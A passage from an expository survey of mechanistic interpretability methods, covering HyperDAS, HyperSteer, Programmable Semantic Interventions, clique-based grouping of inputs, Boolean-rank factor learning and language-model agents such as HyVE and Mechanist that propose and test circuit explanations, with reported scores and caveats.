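A single reflection changes a large subspace only slightly, because it leaves every direction perpendicular to v unchanged. The main experiments used subspaces with 128 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so by the formula, the subspaces for any two concepts share at least 126 dimensions. Sun and colleagues found that the vectors v for one attribute cluster together, and they suggest that this might explain how HyperDAS separates attributes. If so, editing a city's country differs from editing its language only in the choice of tokens and in at most two dimensions of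 the subspace.

### Safeguards against empty solutions

A hypernetwork with this much freedom can score well without locating anything. Suppose the base is "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the country of" and the description names the latitude. The right output is "Austria", because a new latitude should not change the country. But the hypernetwork has access to the base prompt, so it can learn to make no edit whenever the prompt and the description concern different attributes. Iso would then be nearly perfect even if the subspace for latitude also contained the country.

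Sun and colleagues prevent this by hiding part of the base prompt from the hypernetwork, starting from the words that reveal which attribute the prompt asks about. HyperDAS must then select an edit for latitude without information about whether the prompt asks about latitude.

Gradient descent needs fractional weights to improve the pairing gradually, but they cause another problem. If "nna" puts a weight of 0.7 on "Paris" and "is" puts 0.6 on it, HyperDAS would copy the source city into two places. When testing, the researchers set each weight to 0 or 1. A pair gets a 1 only if its weight is the highest for both of its tokens, so "nna" keeps "Paris" and "is" goes unedited. To prepare HyperDAS for this test, they add a sparsity loss, which penalises any source token whose weights add up to more than 1, as they do here (1.3). The penalty starts halfway through training and then grows.

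The right penalty strength is hard to judge from the training score. On occupations, Sun and colleagues trained versions with no penalty, a moderate penalty and an excessive penalty. All three had a Disentangle score of about 94% with fractional weights, but the versions with no penalty and an excessive penalty did badly once the researchers snapped the weights. The version with no penalty copied the last token of the source entity into most of the base sentence, and the version with an excessive penalty blended all the hidden states together.

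These safeguards exclude solutions that depend on spreading an edit over many tokens or on knowing the question, but not a misleading direction at a single token, like the one that works through a dormant pathway in the copying network. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that false positives remain a risk and that the method works only for concepts the model stores linearly.

### Results and cost

Sun and colleagues trained HyperDAS both with a separate hypernetwork for each of the five kinds of entity (domains) and with one hypernetwork for all five. They also trained symmetric versions, which must pick tokens in the base and source by the same criterion. The table gives percentages for Llama 3 8B at the best layer between 10 and 15.

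| Method | Cities: Cause / Iso | Verbs: Cause / Iso | Disentangle, all five domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | 55.8 / 77.9 | 74.3 / 79.6 | 76.0 |
| HyperDAS, one per domain | 70.8 / 93.9 | 93.0 / 98.9 | 84.7 |
| HyperDAS, one for all domains | 58.8 / 90.5 | 86.9 / 95.8 | 80.7 |
| Symmetric HyperDAS, one per domain | 76.9 / 90.9 | 42.3 / 82.9 | 76.9 |
| Symmetric HyperDAS, one for all domains | 16.8 / 94.7 | 13.6 / 97.8 | 54.8 |

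With a hypernetwork for each domain, HyperDAS beat multi-task DAS by almost nine points, but the improvement was uneven. The Cause score stayed at about 55% for Nobel laureates and about 50% for occupations, so nearly half of the swaps that should have changed the answer still failed.

HyperDAS needs about 2.4 times as much computation as multi-task DAS to train on one attribute for one pass through the data. This comparison favors multi-task DAS because people had already chosen which token it would edit. Training multi-task DAS at three candidate tokens would take more computation than training HyperDAS once.

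Llama takes 16 GB of memory. HyperDAS adds 52 GB however many attributes it covers, while multi-task DAS adds 4.1 GB for each attribute. For all 23 attributes, the total is 68 GB with HyperDAS and 110.3 GB with multi-task DAS. HyperDAS loses this advantage if a researcher studies a dozen attributes or fewer, or trains multi-task DAS on one attribute at a time.

### Reading from one token and writing to another

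For cities whose names have three tokens, the version with the best average almost always takes the information from the last token of the name in the source but, unexpectedly, tends to write it to the second-last token of the name in the base.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to know where Llama stores a city's country. A causal abstraction maps the country to one part of the network, where researchers both read and set its value. When the place where they can read the value differs from the place where they can set it, a successful swap shows that later layers respond to information about the country at the second-last token, but not that this information is normally there.

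One harmless explanation is that the last token is still collecting information from earlier tokens at this depth, so an edit to the second-last token reaches it a few layers later. Another is that the transplanted state may never occur naturally at the second-last token and may trigger behaviour Llama doesn't otherwise show. Sun and colleagues report the pattern but do not test either explanation.

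For cities, the symmetric version used the last token in both prompts and had a slightly higher Disentangle score than the asymmetric version, 83.9% compared with 82.4%. But for verbs, requiring symmetry lowered the score from 96.0% to 62.6%. When one symmetric hypernetwork had to cover all domains, it changed almost nothing. Its Cause scores were between 2% and 22%, and its average Disentangle score of 54.8% is barely above what a method would get by never editing. The claim that HyperDAS has found where a variable is stored is therefore well supported for cities but doubtful for verbs.

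The choice of layer also affects what HyperDAS finds. At layer 7, it often intervened on the marker at the start of the text or on seemingly random tokens. At layer 29, it often intervened on punctuation, such as an opening brace, in prompts formatted as computer data. Nobody had known such tokens to store attributes of cities. HyperDAS may have found a storage location that no researcher would have proposed, or it may have found a convenient place from which to change the output.

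HyperDAS thus automates the search for tokens and directions, but only within a layer that the researcher selects. A person still has to name the concept, so HyperDAS will not show whether Llama represents a city's time zone unless someone thinks to test for it. The lookup model must also still supply a counterfactual label for every pair of prompts. Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on new prompts about attributes from the training data, not on new attributes.

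### From locating concepts to controlling them

Later hypernetworks can handle concepts absent from their training data, but they are designed to steer a model. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) simplifies HyperDAS so that it turns an instruction, such as a request to answer in the style of C++ code, into a vector to add to the model's hidden states. Potts and Geiger were again co-authors.

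HyperSteer's training data contained about 16,000 instructions based on the labels of Gemma Scope's SAE features. On AxBench's steering scale from 0 to 2, HyperSteer scored 0.608 with Gemma 2 2B on instructions that were not in that data. The best earlier method for steering through hidden states, which needs separate training for each concept, scored 0.509. Prompting scored higher than both, at 0.762.

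HyperSteer combines tools from both camps, since an SAE supplied the list of concepts and a supervised network learned to act on them. But it uses no source input and makes no prediction from a high-level model. Its loss rewards text that follows the instruction, so a good score doesn't show whether the model ordinarily uses a variable for that concept.

In *HyperTransport*, Maiorca, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) describe a hypernetwork that controls image generators, and they name HyperSteer as the closest earlier work. They trained the hypernetwork on 610 visual concepts, such as artistic styles, and tested it on 167 others. It produces an edit in a fraction of a second, while methods that fit each concept separately take minutes. It matched the best of those methods at making the concept appear in the image.

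Work on locating variables has attracted less competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one team entered the part of a public contest that used MIB's tests for causal variables. The team improved on existing results with low-dimensional mappings and with non-linear ones, which carry a greater risk of false matches.

### Declaring the possible answers

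PSI addresses a different part of the researcher's work. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out that the high-level model affects IIA only through the outputs it predicts. Any two high-level models that predict the same outputs after every swap will therefore have the same IIA, so the researcher might as well state those outputs directly.

Muratore and Mathis call a statement of this kind a semantic program. It consists of a library, which lists the answers that correspond to the possible values of a variable, and a transfer rule, which specifies the answer an intervention should produce.

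The main example is a multiple-choice question in which the variable is the position of the correct option. The base input consists of a statement that coconuts are brown, a question about their colour, and four colours labelled X, C, P and A, with brown in second place. The library consists of these four labels in order, and the researcher does not have to specify which is correct.

The frozen model supplies the numbers. Suppose it gives C a probability of 0.70 and each of the other labels 0.05. If pᵢ is the probability of the i-th label, the program uses two quantities:

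Z = Σᵢ pᵢ and qᵢ = pᵢ/Z.

Z is the share of the model's probability that the library covers, here 0.85. A low value would mean that the model is likely to produce an output outside the library. The vector q, called the reading, is (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06), so of the four positions, the model gives the second by far the highest probability.

The source is another question, with the labels K, B, Q and D, and its fourth option is correct. Suppose the model's reading for it is (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.85). Under the simplest transfer rule, a full swap, the base takes on the source's reading, so the model should favour the fourth label in the base and change its answer from C to A. If the subspace carried the answer's letter instead of its position, the model would answer D.

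Training resembles DAS. PSI pairs the prompts at random, swaps a linear subspace, and adjusts the directions to bring the model's reading after the swap closer to the target reading τ. The loss is the cross-entropy, which separates into

−Σᵢ τᵢ log pᵢ = H(τ) + KL(τ‖q) − log Z,

where p, q and Z now describe the model after the swap. The entropy H(τ) does not depend on the subspace. The second term measures how far the reading is from the target, and the third is small when the model keeps its probability on the listed answers. For most tasks, Muratore and Mathis leave out the third term and train only on the choice among the listed answers. They keep the subspace linear because, as Sutter and colleagues showed, success with a non-linear mapping proves less.

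Other variables need a different transfer rule. If the variable is a city's continent, a swap should change the answer only when the base asks about the continent. The researcher therefore adds a switch γ, which is 1 for such prompts and 0 for the rest:

τ = γq(source) + (1 − γ)q(base).

### How much the declaration saves

Muratore and Mathis contrast PSI with methods that require an executable algorithm. For multiple-choice questions, the approaches differ less than this suggests. MIB's high-level model takes the position variable from a table that lists the right position for each question, so Mueller and colleagues needed to know the right answers but did not have to explain how a language model works them out either. PSI replaces this table with readings from the language model, but the researcher still provides the variable and its effect on the output.

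The researcher still chooses the variable, but the choice is hidden in the library. Listing a prompt's own labels in order tests for the position of the answer. Muratore and Mathis use a library of all 26 letters to test for the letter of the answer. A researcher who had never thought of position as a variable would have had no reason to write the list of labels.

The next table shows how well PSI finds the variables in MIB. The figures are IIA in percent, averaged over the model's layers. The last column gives the result for random subspaces of the same size.

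| Variable | Language model | DAS | PSI | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, colour questions | Gemma 2 2B | 77 | 76 | 33 |
| Position, colour questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | 80 | 33 |
| Position, science questions | Gemma 2 2B | 76 | 71 | 33 |
| Position, science questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 80 | 33 |
| Carried one | Gemma 2 2B | 31 | 38 | 26 |
| Carried one | Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 52 | 26 |
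| Continent of a city | Gemma 2 2B | 75 | 68 | 61 |
| Continent of a city | Llama 3.1 8B | 75 | 64 | 62 |

PSI used more prompts and more training than DAS did in its published results. When Muratore and Mathis gave both methods the same training budget on one variable, DAS reached 91.7% at a single layer, and PSI reached between 89.0% and 92.0% depending on how it treated the third term of the loss. The two methods are therefore about equally good at multiple-choice questions. PSI does worse on cities because the model's readings are less clear there. When the prompt asked for a continent, the model's top-ranked entry in the library was correct only 43.8% of the time.

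Matching the pairs of prompts carefully made little difference. With the model's own readings as targets, shuffling which source went with which base changed the IIA by less than a tenth of a point. This partly answers the worry that researchers bias the test by selecting pairs that suit their hypothesis. But researchers still choose the prompt format, and all of these prompts are questions with four labelled options.

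Changing the labels showed that the explanation was incomplete. Subspaces trained on questions with capital letters worked for every pair when both prompts used lowercase letters. When the base had digits as labels, the model followed the source in fewer than half of the swaps, even though it answered 95% of such questions correctly without intervention. It must therefore use something besides this subspace to answer them. DAS had the same gap, and neither method identifies what else the model uses.

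### Learning from the model's own mistakes

Training subspaces without an answer key is most useful where the model is wrong. Muratore and Mathis used 2,241 school science questions, about 80% of which Gemma 2 2B answered correctly. They trained one set of subspaces on the model's own readings and another on the correct answers, then tested whether a swap made the model choose the option it had favoured in the source.

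Subspaces trained on the model's readings succeeded in 94.8% of the test pairs, compared with 92.4% for those trained on correct answers. On the 111 pairs where the model had answered the source question wrongly, the rates were 85.9% and 72.1%. A swap transfers whatever state the model was in, even a mistaken one, so the correct answer, which describes the task, may not match what is transferred. Most of the advantage came from preserving the model's confidence, since targets that kept only its most probable option and that option's probability reached 84.7% on these pairs.

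The subspaces trained on correct answers scored slightly higher on MIB's official metric for the same questions, at 71.5% compared with 70.0%. That metric includes only questions the model gets right, so it doesn't measure how the two sets of subspaces differ on questions the model gets wrong. The model's own readings are the better target for a researcher who wants to know how a model arrives at its answers, right or wrong.

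### Requesting an answer without a source

A library also lets the researcher request an answer directly. Muratore and Mathis add a controller that compares the requested reading with the current one and turns the difference into an edit inside the subspace. If ℓ converts a reading into log-odds, the edit is

ζ = G(ℓ(requested) − ℓ(current)),

where G is a matrix learned together with the subspace. The researchers cap the size of the edit at what swaps between real prompts would typically produce.

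On the colour questions, Gemma 2 2B gave the requested option in 94.8% of new requests, coincidentally the same figure as for the swaps on science questions. The same controller reached 81.7% in a subspace found by DAS and 34.2% in a random one. Training for control lowered IIA slightly, by 1.9 points, and raised the success rate of requests by 7.9 points.

Reliable control is weaker evidence about the model's algorithm than it may seem. A random subspace fails, so the directions matter. But Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that an edit can change the output through a pathway unrelated to the variable, and that more than one subspace may satisfy the same program.

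### Where writing the answers means solving the task

For some variables, the researcher saves no work. For 47 + 28, the variable might be whether adding the units digits produces a carry. The library then contains 75, the sum with the carry, and 65, the sum without it. To write down these two numbers, the researcher must know how to add and what answer results from forgetting the carry. Muratore and Mathis concede that this amounts to solving the task.

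The results for addition are also much weaker. Gemma 2 2B gave the requested sum in about 64% of cases, where guessing between the two sums would give 50%. In another test, the model preferred the expected sum to the alternative after 71.3% of swaps but wrote it after only 46.3%, because it often wrote a number that was not in the library. Grading only the choice between listed answers would have missed these failures.

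Protein folding would be harder still, because a researcher who cannot predict a protein's structure cannot list the structures that different values of an intermediate variable would produce. PSI extends causal abstraction to tasks where people can list the possible answers without knowing the right one, such as multiple-choice questions, but not to tasks where even listing them requires a method nobody has.

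HyperDAS and PSI reduce the researcher's work in different ways. Muratore and Mathis describe the two as independent, so a researcher could in principle combine them. The researcher would still have to supply the variable, as the table shows for each method on its own.

| What the method needs | DAS | Boundless DAS | HyperDAS | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and prompts | Researcher chooses | Researcher chooses | Researcher chooses | Researcher chooses |
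| Variable | Researcher chooses | Researcher chooses | Researcher describes it in words | Researcher builds it into the list of answers |
| Effect of the variable on the output | High-level model | High-level model | High-level model | List of answers and transfer rule |
| Target for each swap | High-level model computes it | High-level model computes it | High-level model computes it | Transfer rule applied to the network's own readings |
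| Pairs of base and source | Researcher prepares them | Researcher prepares them | Researcher prepares them | Random pairing |
| Correct answers | Needed for targets and to filter prompts | Needed for targets and to filter prompts | Needed for targets and to filter prompts | Optional, to filter prompts |
| Layer | Researcher tries several | Researcher tries several | Researcher tries several | Researcher tries several |
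| Token | Researcher tries several | Researcher tries several | Training finds it | Researcher tries several |
| Subspace size | Researcher tries several | Training finds it | Researcher tries several | Researcher sets it |
| Subspace directions | Training finds them | Training finds them | Training finds them | Training finds them |

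## Automated search for the algorithm itself

HyperDAS and PSI leave the choice of variable to the researcher. Muratore and Mathis point out that researchers normally commit to an algorithm before they study the network they expect to run it. Several groups have instead tried to let the network's responses shape the high-level model. Some start from a list of candidate algorithms, some from a single poor one, and some from recorded activations. Others use a language model to generate the candidates.

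### Different algorithms for different inputs

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) start from human-written candidate algorithms and work out which one fits which inputs. They trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each between 1 and 10, until it made no mistakes. A network could add X and Y first, or Y and Z, or X and Z. At any layer, it may also not have started adding, or may already have finished. They wrote a high-level model for each possibility, with a single intermediate variable P. For example, if the network adds X and Y first, P = X + Y and the output is P + Z.

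They ran DAS at each of the 12 layers. Up to layer 4, DAS could locate X, Y and Z separately, so the network had not yet added anything. By layer 11, it could locate only the full sum. In the layers between, every informative model had a moderate IIA. X + Y scored higher than the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes tokens from left to right and has no access to Z when it reaches Y.

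A middling IIA, such as 70%, could mean that the network runs the algorithm on most inputs, or that the algorithm is wrong but often predicts the right output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* dealt with this by searching 1,000 examples for the largest set on which every swap succeeded. Pîslar and colleagues found that approach too rigid, because a single failed swap keeps two inputs out of the same set.

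Their combined model assigns each input to one of the candidates. Inputs that fit none of them go to a trivial model, in which P is the complete sum and the output copies it. The trivial model is always correct but gives no information about how the network adds. The strength of a hypothesis is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model, and its faithfulness is its IIA. A researcher can always raise faithfulness by moving poorly fitting inputs to the trivial model, but the hypothesis then explains fewer inputs.

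To match inputs to candidate algorithms, the researchers test every pair of inputs by moving an intermediate result from each into the other. For example, if the network starts by adding the first two numbers, it computes 5 for 2 + 3 + 4 and 6 for 5 + 1 + 2. Moving the 6 into the first sum should give 6 + 4 = 10, and moving the 5 into the second should give 5 + 2 = 7. The pair scores 1 if both predictions are correct, 0.5 if one is and 0 if neither is. For each candidate, the procedure ranks the inputs by total score and adds them to a set one by one as long as the average score stays above a chosen threshold. The candidate with the largest set keeps those inputs, and the procedure repeats with the rest.

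At layer 7, combinations covered more inputs than single models when the researchers required an IIA of at least 0.9, but the difference disappeared at 0.8. They also tested GPT-2 on a logic task with 64 inputs, in which it had to evaluate expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". The network could evaluate these from the inside out, or it could use De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (A and B)" into "not A or not B". When the researchers required an IIA of 1, no single model covered more than half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%.

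Part of this gain is automatic, because the procedure begins with the largest set of inputs that any one candidate can explain. A combination therefore never covers fewer inputs than its best member. The threshold also applies only to swaps between inputs in the same set. The procedure produces a list of inputs for each algorithm, but no rule that explains what those inputs have in common.

People still write every candidate algorithm, so combining them doesn't answer most of the objection. It does let researchers recognise a network that mixes two familiar algorithms, even if nobody had suspected a mixture.

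### Grouping inputs by whether swaps succeed

*Bucketing the Good Apples*, a 2026 paper that Geiger also co-wrote, uses the same pairwise swaps to improve a partly wrong hypothesis. It builds an interchangeability graph, in which each point is an input that the network answers correctly. Two points are connected if swaps between those inputs succeed in both directions for every variable in the high-level model. The high-level model correctly predicts every swap within a clique, which is a set of points that are all connected to each other.

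Finding the largest clique in a big graph can take too much computation, and a few stray failures would break up an otherwise coherent group. The researchers therefore look for near-cliques, which contain at least 98% of the possible connections. A group of 50 inputs has 1,225 possible connections, so up to 24 may be missing. The search starts separately from each of the ten best-connected inputs, adds one input at a time and keeps the largest group.

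The researchers then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. If it succeeds, the groups probably reflect a general property of the inputs, and the features the classifier relies on may show what that property is.

### Rebuilding a formula from its output

A toy logic task shows how a division of the inputs can reveal a missing variable. The network receives six tokens, t0 to t5, and must evaluate a formula built from three comparisons:

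- o1 is true if t2 differs from t4.
- o2 is true if t0 differs from t5.
- o3 is true if t1 equals t3.

The right answer is o5 = (o1 AND o2) OR o3. GPT-2 Small, trained on inputs and answers alone, reached 99.7% accuracy. The formula (o1 OR o3) AND (o2 OR o3) always gives the same answers, so we cannot tell from the network's answers which formula it uses.

The researchers began with a high-level model whose only variable was the answer, o5. DAS found an almost perfect match for o5 at the end of the prompt, as expected for a network that answers correctly. It also found a partial match at an earlier token in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78.

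The researchers grouped the inputs by the results of their swaps at this earlier place, and o1 AND o2 was false in one group and true in the other. Swaps within each group nearly always succeeded, while swaps between the groups often failed. One would expect this pattern if the direction contains o3 and not the answer. After a swap, the network would then combine the base's value of o1 AND o2 with the source's value of o3, whereas the high-level model predicts the source's answer.

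| o1 AND o2 in the base | o1 AND o2 in the source | Output if the direction contains o3 | Counterfactual label | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | Source's o3 | Source's o3 | Always |
| True | True | True | True | Always |
| False | True | Source's o3 | True | If the source's o3 is true |
| True | False | True | Source's o3 | If the source's o3 is true |

Suppose the three comparisons are independent and each is true half the time. The base and source then come from different groups in 3/8 of pairs, and half of those swaps fail. The expected IIA is 1 − 3/16, or about 0.81, close to the 0.78 found with DAS. The successes in the group where o1 AND o2 is true are weak evidence, because every answer there is "true".

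The division suggested a new variable, o4 = o1 AND o2. DAS located o4 almost perfectly at a later token in layer 7, and found a partial match for it at an earlier token in layer 5. When the researchers grouped the inputs again at this second partial match, o1 was false for every input in one group, so they split o4 into o1 and o2. They searched for the individual comparisons and found o3 at the first partial match, as expected from the table, and o1 at the second.

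The researchers conclude that the network computes (o1 AND o2) OR o3. A network that instead computed (o1 OR o3) AND (o2 OR o3) would include o3 in both intermediate values, so o4, which is o1 AND o2, would probably not appear separately. Swapping that network's final output instead of o4 would give the wrong answer in 3/8 of pairs. The near-perfect match for o4 is therefore good evidence, especially since DAS was limited to one dimension and had little room to compute o4 itself. Searching for o1 OR o3 and o2 OR o3 would be a useful further check, because two algorithms can sometimes pass the same tests.

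The paper presents this as recovering a hypothesis from scratch, which is true of the formula but not of its variables. The graph sorts inputs into two unlabeled groups, and someone has to notice that o1 AND o2 separates them. One of the classifiers received the truth values of o1, o2 and o3, so the researchers had already supplied the right variables. A second classifier used SAE features and made largely the same predictions, which suggests that an SAE could sometimes supply the variables instead.

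### The same method on language models

The researchers next tested a hypothesis about Gemma 2 2B that they knew to be incomplete. Each prompt lists ten statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then asks who filled a particular container. According to the hypothesis, the model finds the relevant statement's position in the list and then retrieves the name at that position. When the researchers swapped whole hidden states in layer 15, only 24% of the pairs were interchangeable.

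The group in which swaps succeeded was mainly questions about the first three statements and the last one. Most questions about the fourth to ninth statements fell outside it. The graph contained no information about position, although the researchers needed the positions to describe the groups. An earlier study, co-authored by Geiger, had found the same pattern by plotting the success rate at each position.

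| Classifier that predicts the group | IIA within the predicted group | Interchangeable pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the statement | 90% | 81% |
| SAE features | 98% | 97% |

The share of interchangeable pairs is lower than the IIA because a pair must succeed in both directions (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). The SAE features were better than position at predicting where the hypothesis holds, so they must contain relevant information beyond position. SAEs and causal abstraction complement each other in this experiment because the features describe the inputs and the swaps test the hypothesis. But the groups do not show how Gemma finds the names in the middle of the list.

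In the last experiment, the researchers first used multi-task DAS and RAVEL's prompts to look for a subspace in Llama 3.1 8B that controls the language of a city, but this failed. The IIA on held-out data was only 14.3%, and about 10% of the pairs were interchangeable. Two groups of cities, one English-speaking and one Spanish-speaking, had an IIA of about 98%. The researchers infer that the subspace separates a few large language clusters and does not represent language in general.

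Those two high scores may be even less meaningful than that, because swaps between cities that share a language count as successes even when they have no effect. The groups could just contain the two most common languages in the data. Either way, the grouping exposed a problem that the average score did not explain.

The method still needs a task and an initial candidate, so the researchers call it a structured program search. Their experiments mostly involve one variable at a time, and errors may accumulate in larger models. But the logic task shows that the initial candidate can be just the output, which researchers can propose without knowing how to solve the task. This weakens the claim that researchers must think of the algorithm beforehand. They must still recognise what a group of inputs has in common, which is usually easier than inventing an algorithm. In protein folding, however,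 two groups of proteins might differ in a way that biochemists have no concept for.

### Learning variables from activations

Saulus and colleagues try to learn the entire high-level model from a network's activations, without starting from a candidate. They trace this aim to causal feature learning, a method from the 2010s that groups detailed measurements into larger causes and effects. Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues used it in 2016 to find El Niño in unlabeled climate data.

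The approach depends on an assumption about how neurons influence each other. Suppose neurons 1, 2 and 3 are in one layer and neurons 4, 5 and 6 are in the next. A 1 in this table means that the row's neuron influences the column's neuron.

| | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two intermediate variables, called factors, are enough to explain the whole table. Factor S depends on neurons 1 and 2 and influences neurons 4 and 5. Factor T depends on neurons 2 and 3 and influences neurons 5 and 6. Neuron 2 contributes to both factors and so influences all three later neurons. If A is the table, this relationship is

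A = Q ◇ Rᵀ, with Q = [1 0; 1 1; 0 1] and Rᵀ = [1 1 0; 0 1 1],

where semicolons separate the rows. Q records which neurons feed which factor, and Rᵀ records which neurons each factor influences. The symbol ◇ stands for the Boolean matrix product, which works like ordinary matrix multiplication except that 1 + 1 = 1. Neuron 2 reaches neuron 5 through both S and T, for example, but the entry in the table is still 1.

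A table's Boolean rank is the smallest number of factors that can reproduce it. A low-rank causal graph needs far fewer factors than it has neurons, and these factors are natural candidates for high-level variables. For example, in the network that computes 2 * (3 + 5), the neurons for 3 and 5 might influence later neurons only through their sum, which would then be a factor.

Saulus and colleagues prove that if a network's neurons interact only through such factors, the causal model over the factors is a causal abstraction of the network. This result alone does not identify the factors uniquely, because one could split a factor into two without changing any neuron.

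To rule out such splits, Saulus and colleagues introduce the anchor assumption, which requires each factor to have at least one neuron that feeds no other factor and at least one that no other factor influences. S's anchors are neurons 1 and 4, and T's are neurons 3 and 6. Neuron 1's row then lists exactly what S influences, and neuron 4's column lists exactly what S depends on.

Anchors make the assignment of neurons to factors unique, apart from the order of the factors. Requiring anchors is less strict than requiring a constructive abstraction, in which groups of neurons cannot overlap, so neurons 2 and 5 could not have two roles. Anchors do not determine the scale on which a factor stores its value, but if each factor is a weighted sum of its neurons, only its units and zero point are undetermined.

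In practice, the method learns the table and the factors together by predicting each neuron's activation from the factors that influence it. The training data include runs in which researchers set individual neurons to other values. Researchers must choose the number of factors and limit the number of connections in advance. The limit matters because nearly every neuron in an ordinary network influences every neuron in the next layer at least slightly. A table that recorded all these influences would contain almost entirely 1s, and a single factor would reproduce nearly all of it.

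### From simulations to a trained network

Saulus and colleagues first tried the method on simulated systems with known factors and anchors. Over 13 settings in which the factors' inputs, outputs or both were linear, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. The baseline was high, because randomly mixing the true factors still gave correlations of 0.64 to 0.70. The learned factors reached 0.93 in one setting, compared with a baseline of 0.69, but only 0.73 in another, compared with 0.68. When all the relationships were non-linear, the correlation fell to 0.63, although a measure that detects non-linear relationships gave 0.70 to 0.79.

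The researchers then trained five small networks to judge whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. A person would check whether the last digit is even and whether the digits sum to a multiple of 3. The method learned three factors from each network's 96 hidden neurons. They compared these factors with several concepts, including three irrelevant to the task.

| Concept | Best correlation with a factor | Best score on the non-linear measure |
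|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (irrelevant) | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Divisible by 7 (irrelevant) | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Divisible by 11 (irrelevant) | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Only divisibility by 2 stands out clearly. The correlation of 0.37 with divisibility by 6 does not require a separate factor, because a variable that exactly recorded whether a number is even would have a correlation of 0.45 with divisibility by 6. The sum of the digits scored about the same as divisibility by 5.

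Saulus and colleagues caution that a weak match might mean either that the method failed or that the networks use a shortcut that works only below one million. The researchers cannot tell which from their results, because they identified factors by comparing them with concepts they had already thought of. They have not yet tested whether changing a factor changes a network's answers as predicted.

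With this method, nobody has to write the high-level model, but it relies on assumptions that are hard to check in a trained network. Like an SAE, it also produces numbered factors that somebody must interpret. Extending it to language models would involve choosing a set of axes, because the table describes individual neurons and the residual stream has no privileged axes. Rotating a hidden state would therefore produce a different table.

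### Language models that propose mechanisms

A language model can propose hypotheses in words, which avoids having to interpret numbered factors. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* describes HyVE, an agent that explains circuits, the parts of a network that together produce a behaviour. HyVE tests each hypothesis by writing and running code, and can try up to three for each component.

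The researchers tested HyVE on 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, such as counting how often a letter has occurred so far. They gave HyVE the circuit and some inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. It had to assign each of 163 components to one of five roles, describe the component in words and work out what the whole network does. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were also among the models running HyVE, graded the descriptions of components and tasks, and the researchers kept the lower grade. The table gives scores out of 100, and the last column comes from a separate test on Llama 3 8B.

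| Model running HyVE | Role | Description | Whole task | Code that ran without errors | Llama components correctly described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74 | 46 | 63 | 52 | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79 | 58 | 75 | 93 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 59 | 83 | 80 | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 67 | 25 | 25 | 62 | Not tested |

Always choosing the most common role would have scored 44, so the role scores overstate what the agents understood. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the small transformers but worst on Llama, where it often mistook components that merely correlated with the answer for causes of it. Success on networks designed to follow a tidy program may therefore not carry over to ordinary ones.

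The models had more trouble testing hypotheses than proposing them. In a sample of 17 components, the three stronger closed models almost always based their hypotheses on what they had observed. They were less reliable at designing tests that covered the whole claim and at writing code that worked. Newer models probably make fewer coding errors, but a badly designed test can still mislead even if its code runs correctly.

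The agents also guessed well without testing their guesses. When the researchers removed the testing stage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still identified 65% of the tasks. They also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, running the same model without HyVE's prescribed steps. Claude Code identified as many tasks as HyVE did but intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four others, it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network.

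HyVE needs a circuit that somebody has already located. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) combines the search for features with that for explanations. One agent writes sets of prompts and looks for features that distinguish them, and another tests competing explanations of each feature on new prompts. On Gemma 2 models, the resulting explanations were better than labels a language model wrote in a single attempt.

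*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the process. A person supplies a topic, and a team of agents proposes hypotheses, runs experiments, checks the results and revises the hypotheses. The agents can consult a database of 13,000 studies of how AI models work, as well as research from other fields. Wang and colleagues report that their system proposed better hypotheses than Claude Code and an earlier AI scientist, and ran experiments more reliably when reproducing 16 published papers.

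In one project, Mechanist studied how models handle false beliefs. A prompt might state that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, although it is in New Jersey. The model should answer "New Jersey" when asked where the final is, and "Los Angeles" when asked where James believes it is. Mechanist looked for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, that matter for one question but not the other.

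In Pythia-1B, switching off one head reduced accuracy on James's belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the fact stayed at 71%. Switching off a different set of heads reduced accuracy on the fact from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on James's belief to 100%.

The two sets of heads clearly have different effects, but the results do not show that either set represents a belief. Perhaps one head copies the place named in the prompt while the others favour the place the model learned in training. That would produce the same pattern even if the model had no variable for what James thinks. Interchange interventions could help distinguish these explanations, for instance by using prompts that mention Los Angeles without attributing a belief to anyone. Mechanist found a promising lead, but a high-level model would have to make more specific predictions.

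### Whether an agent has discovered anything

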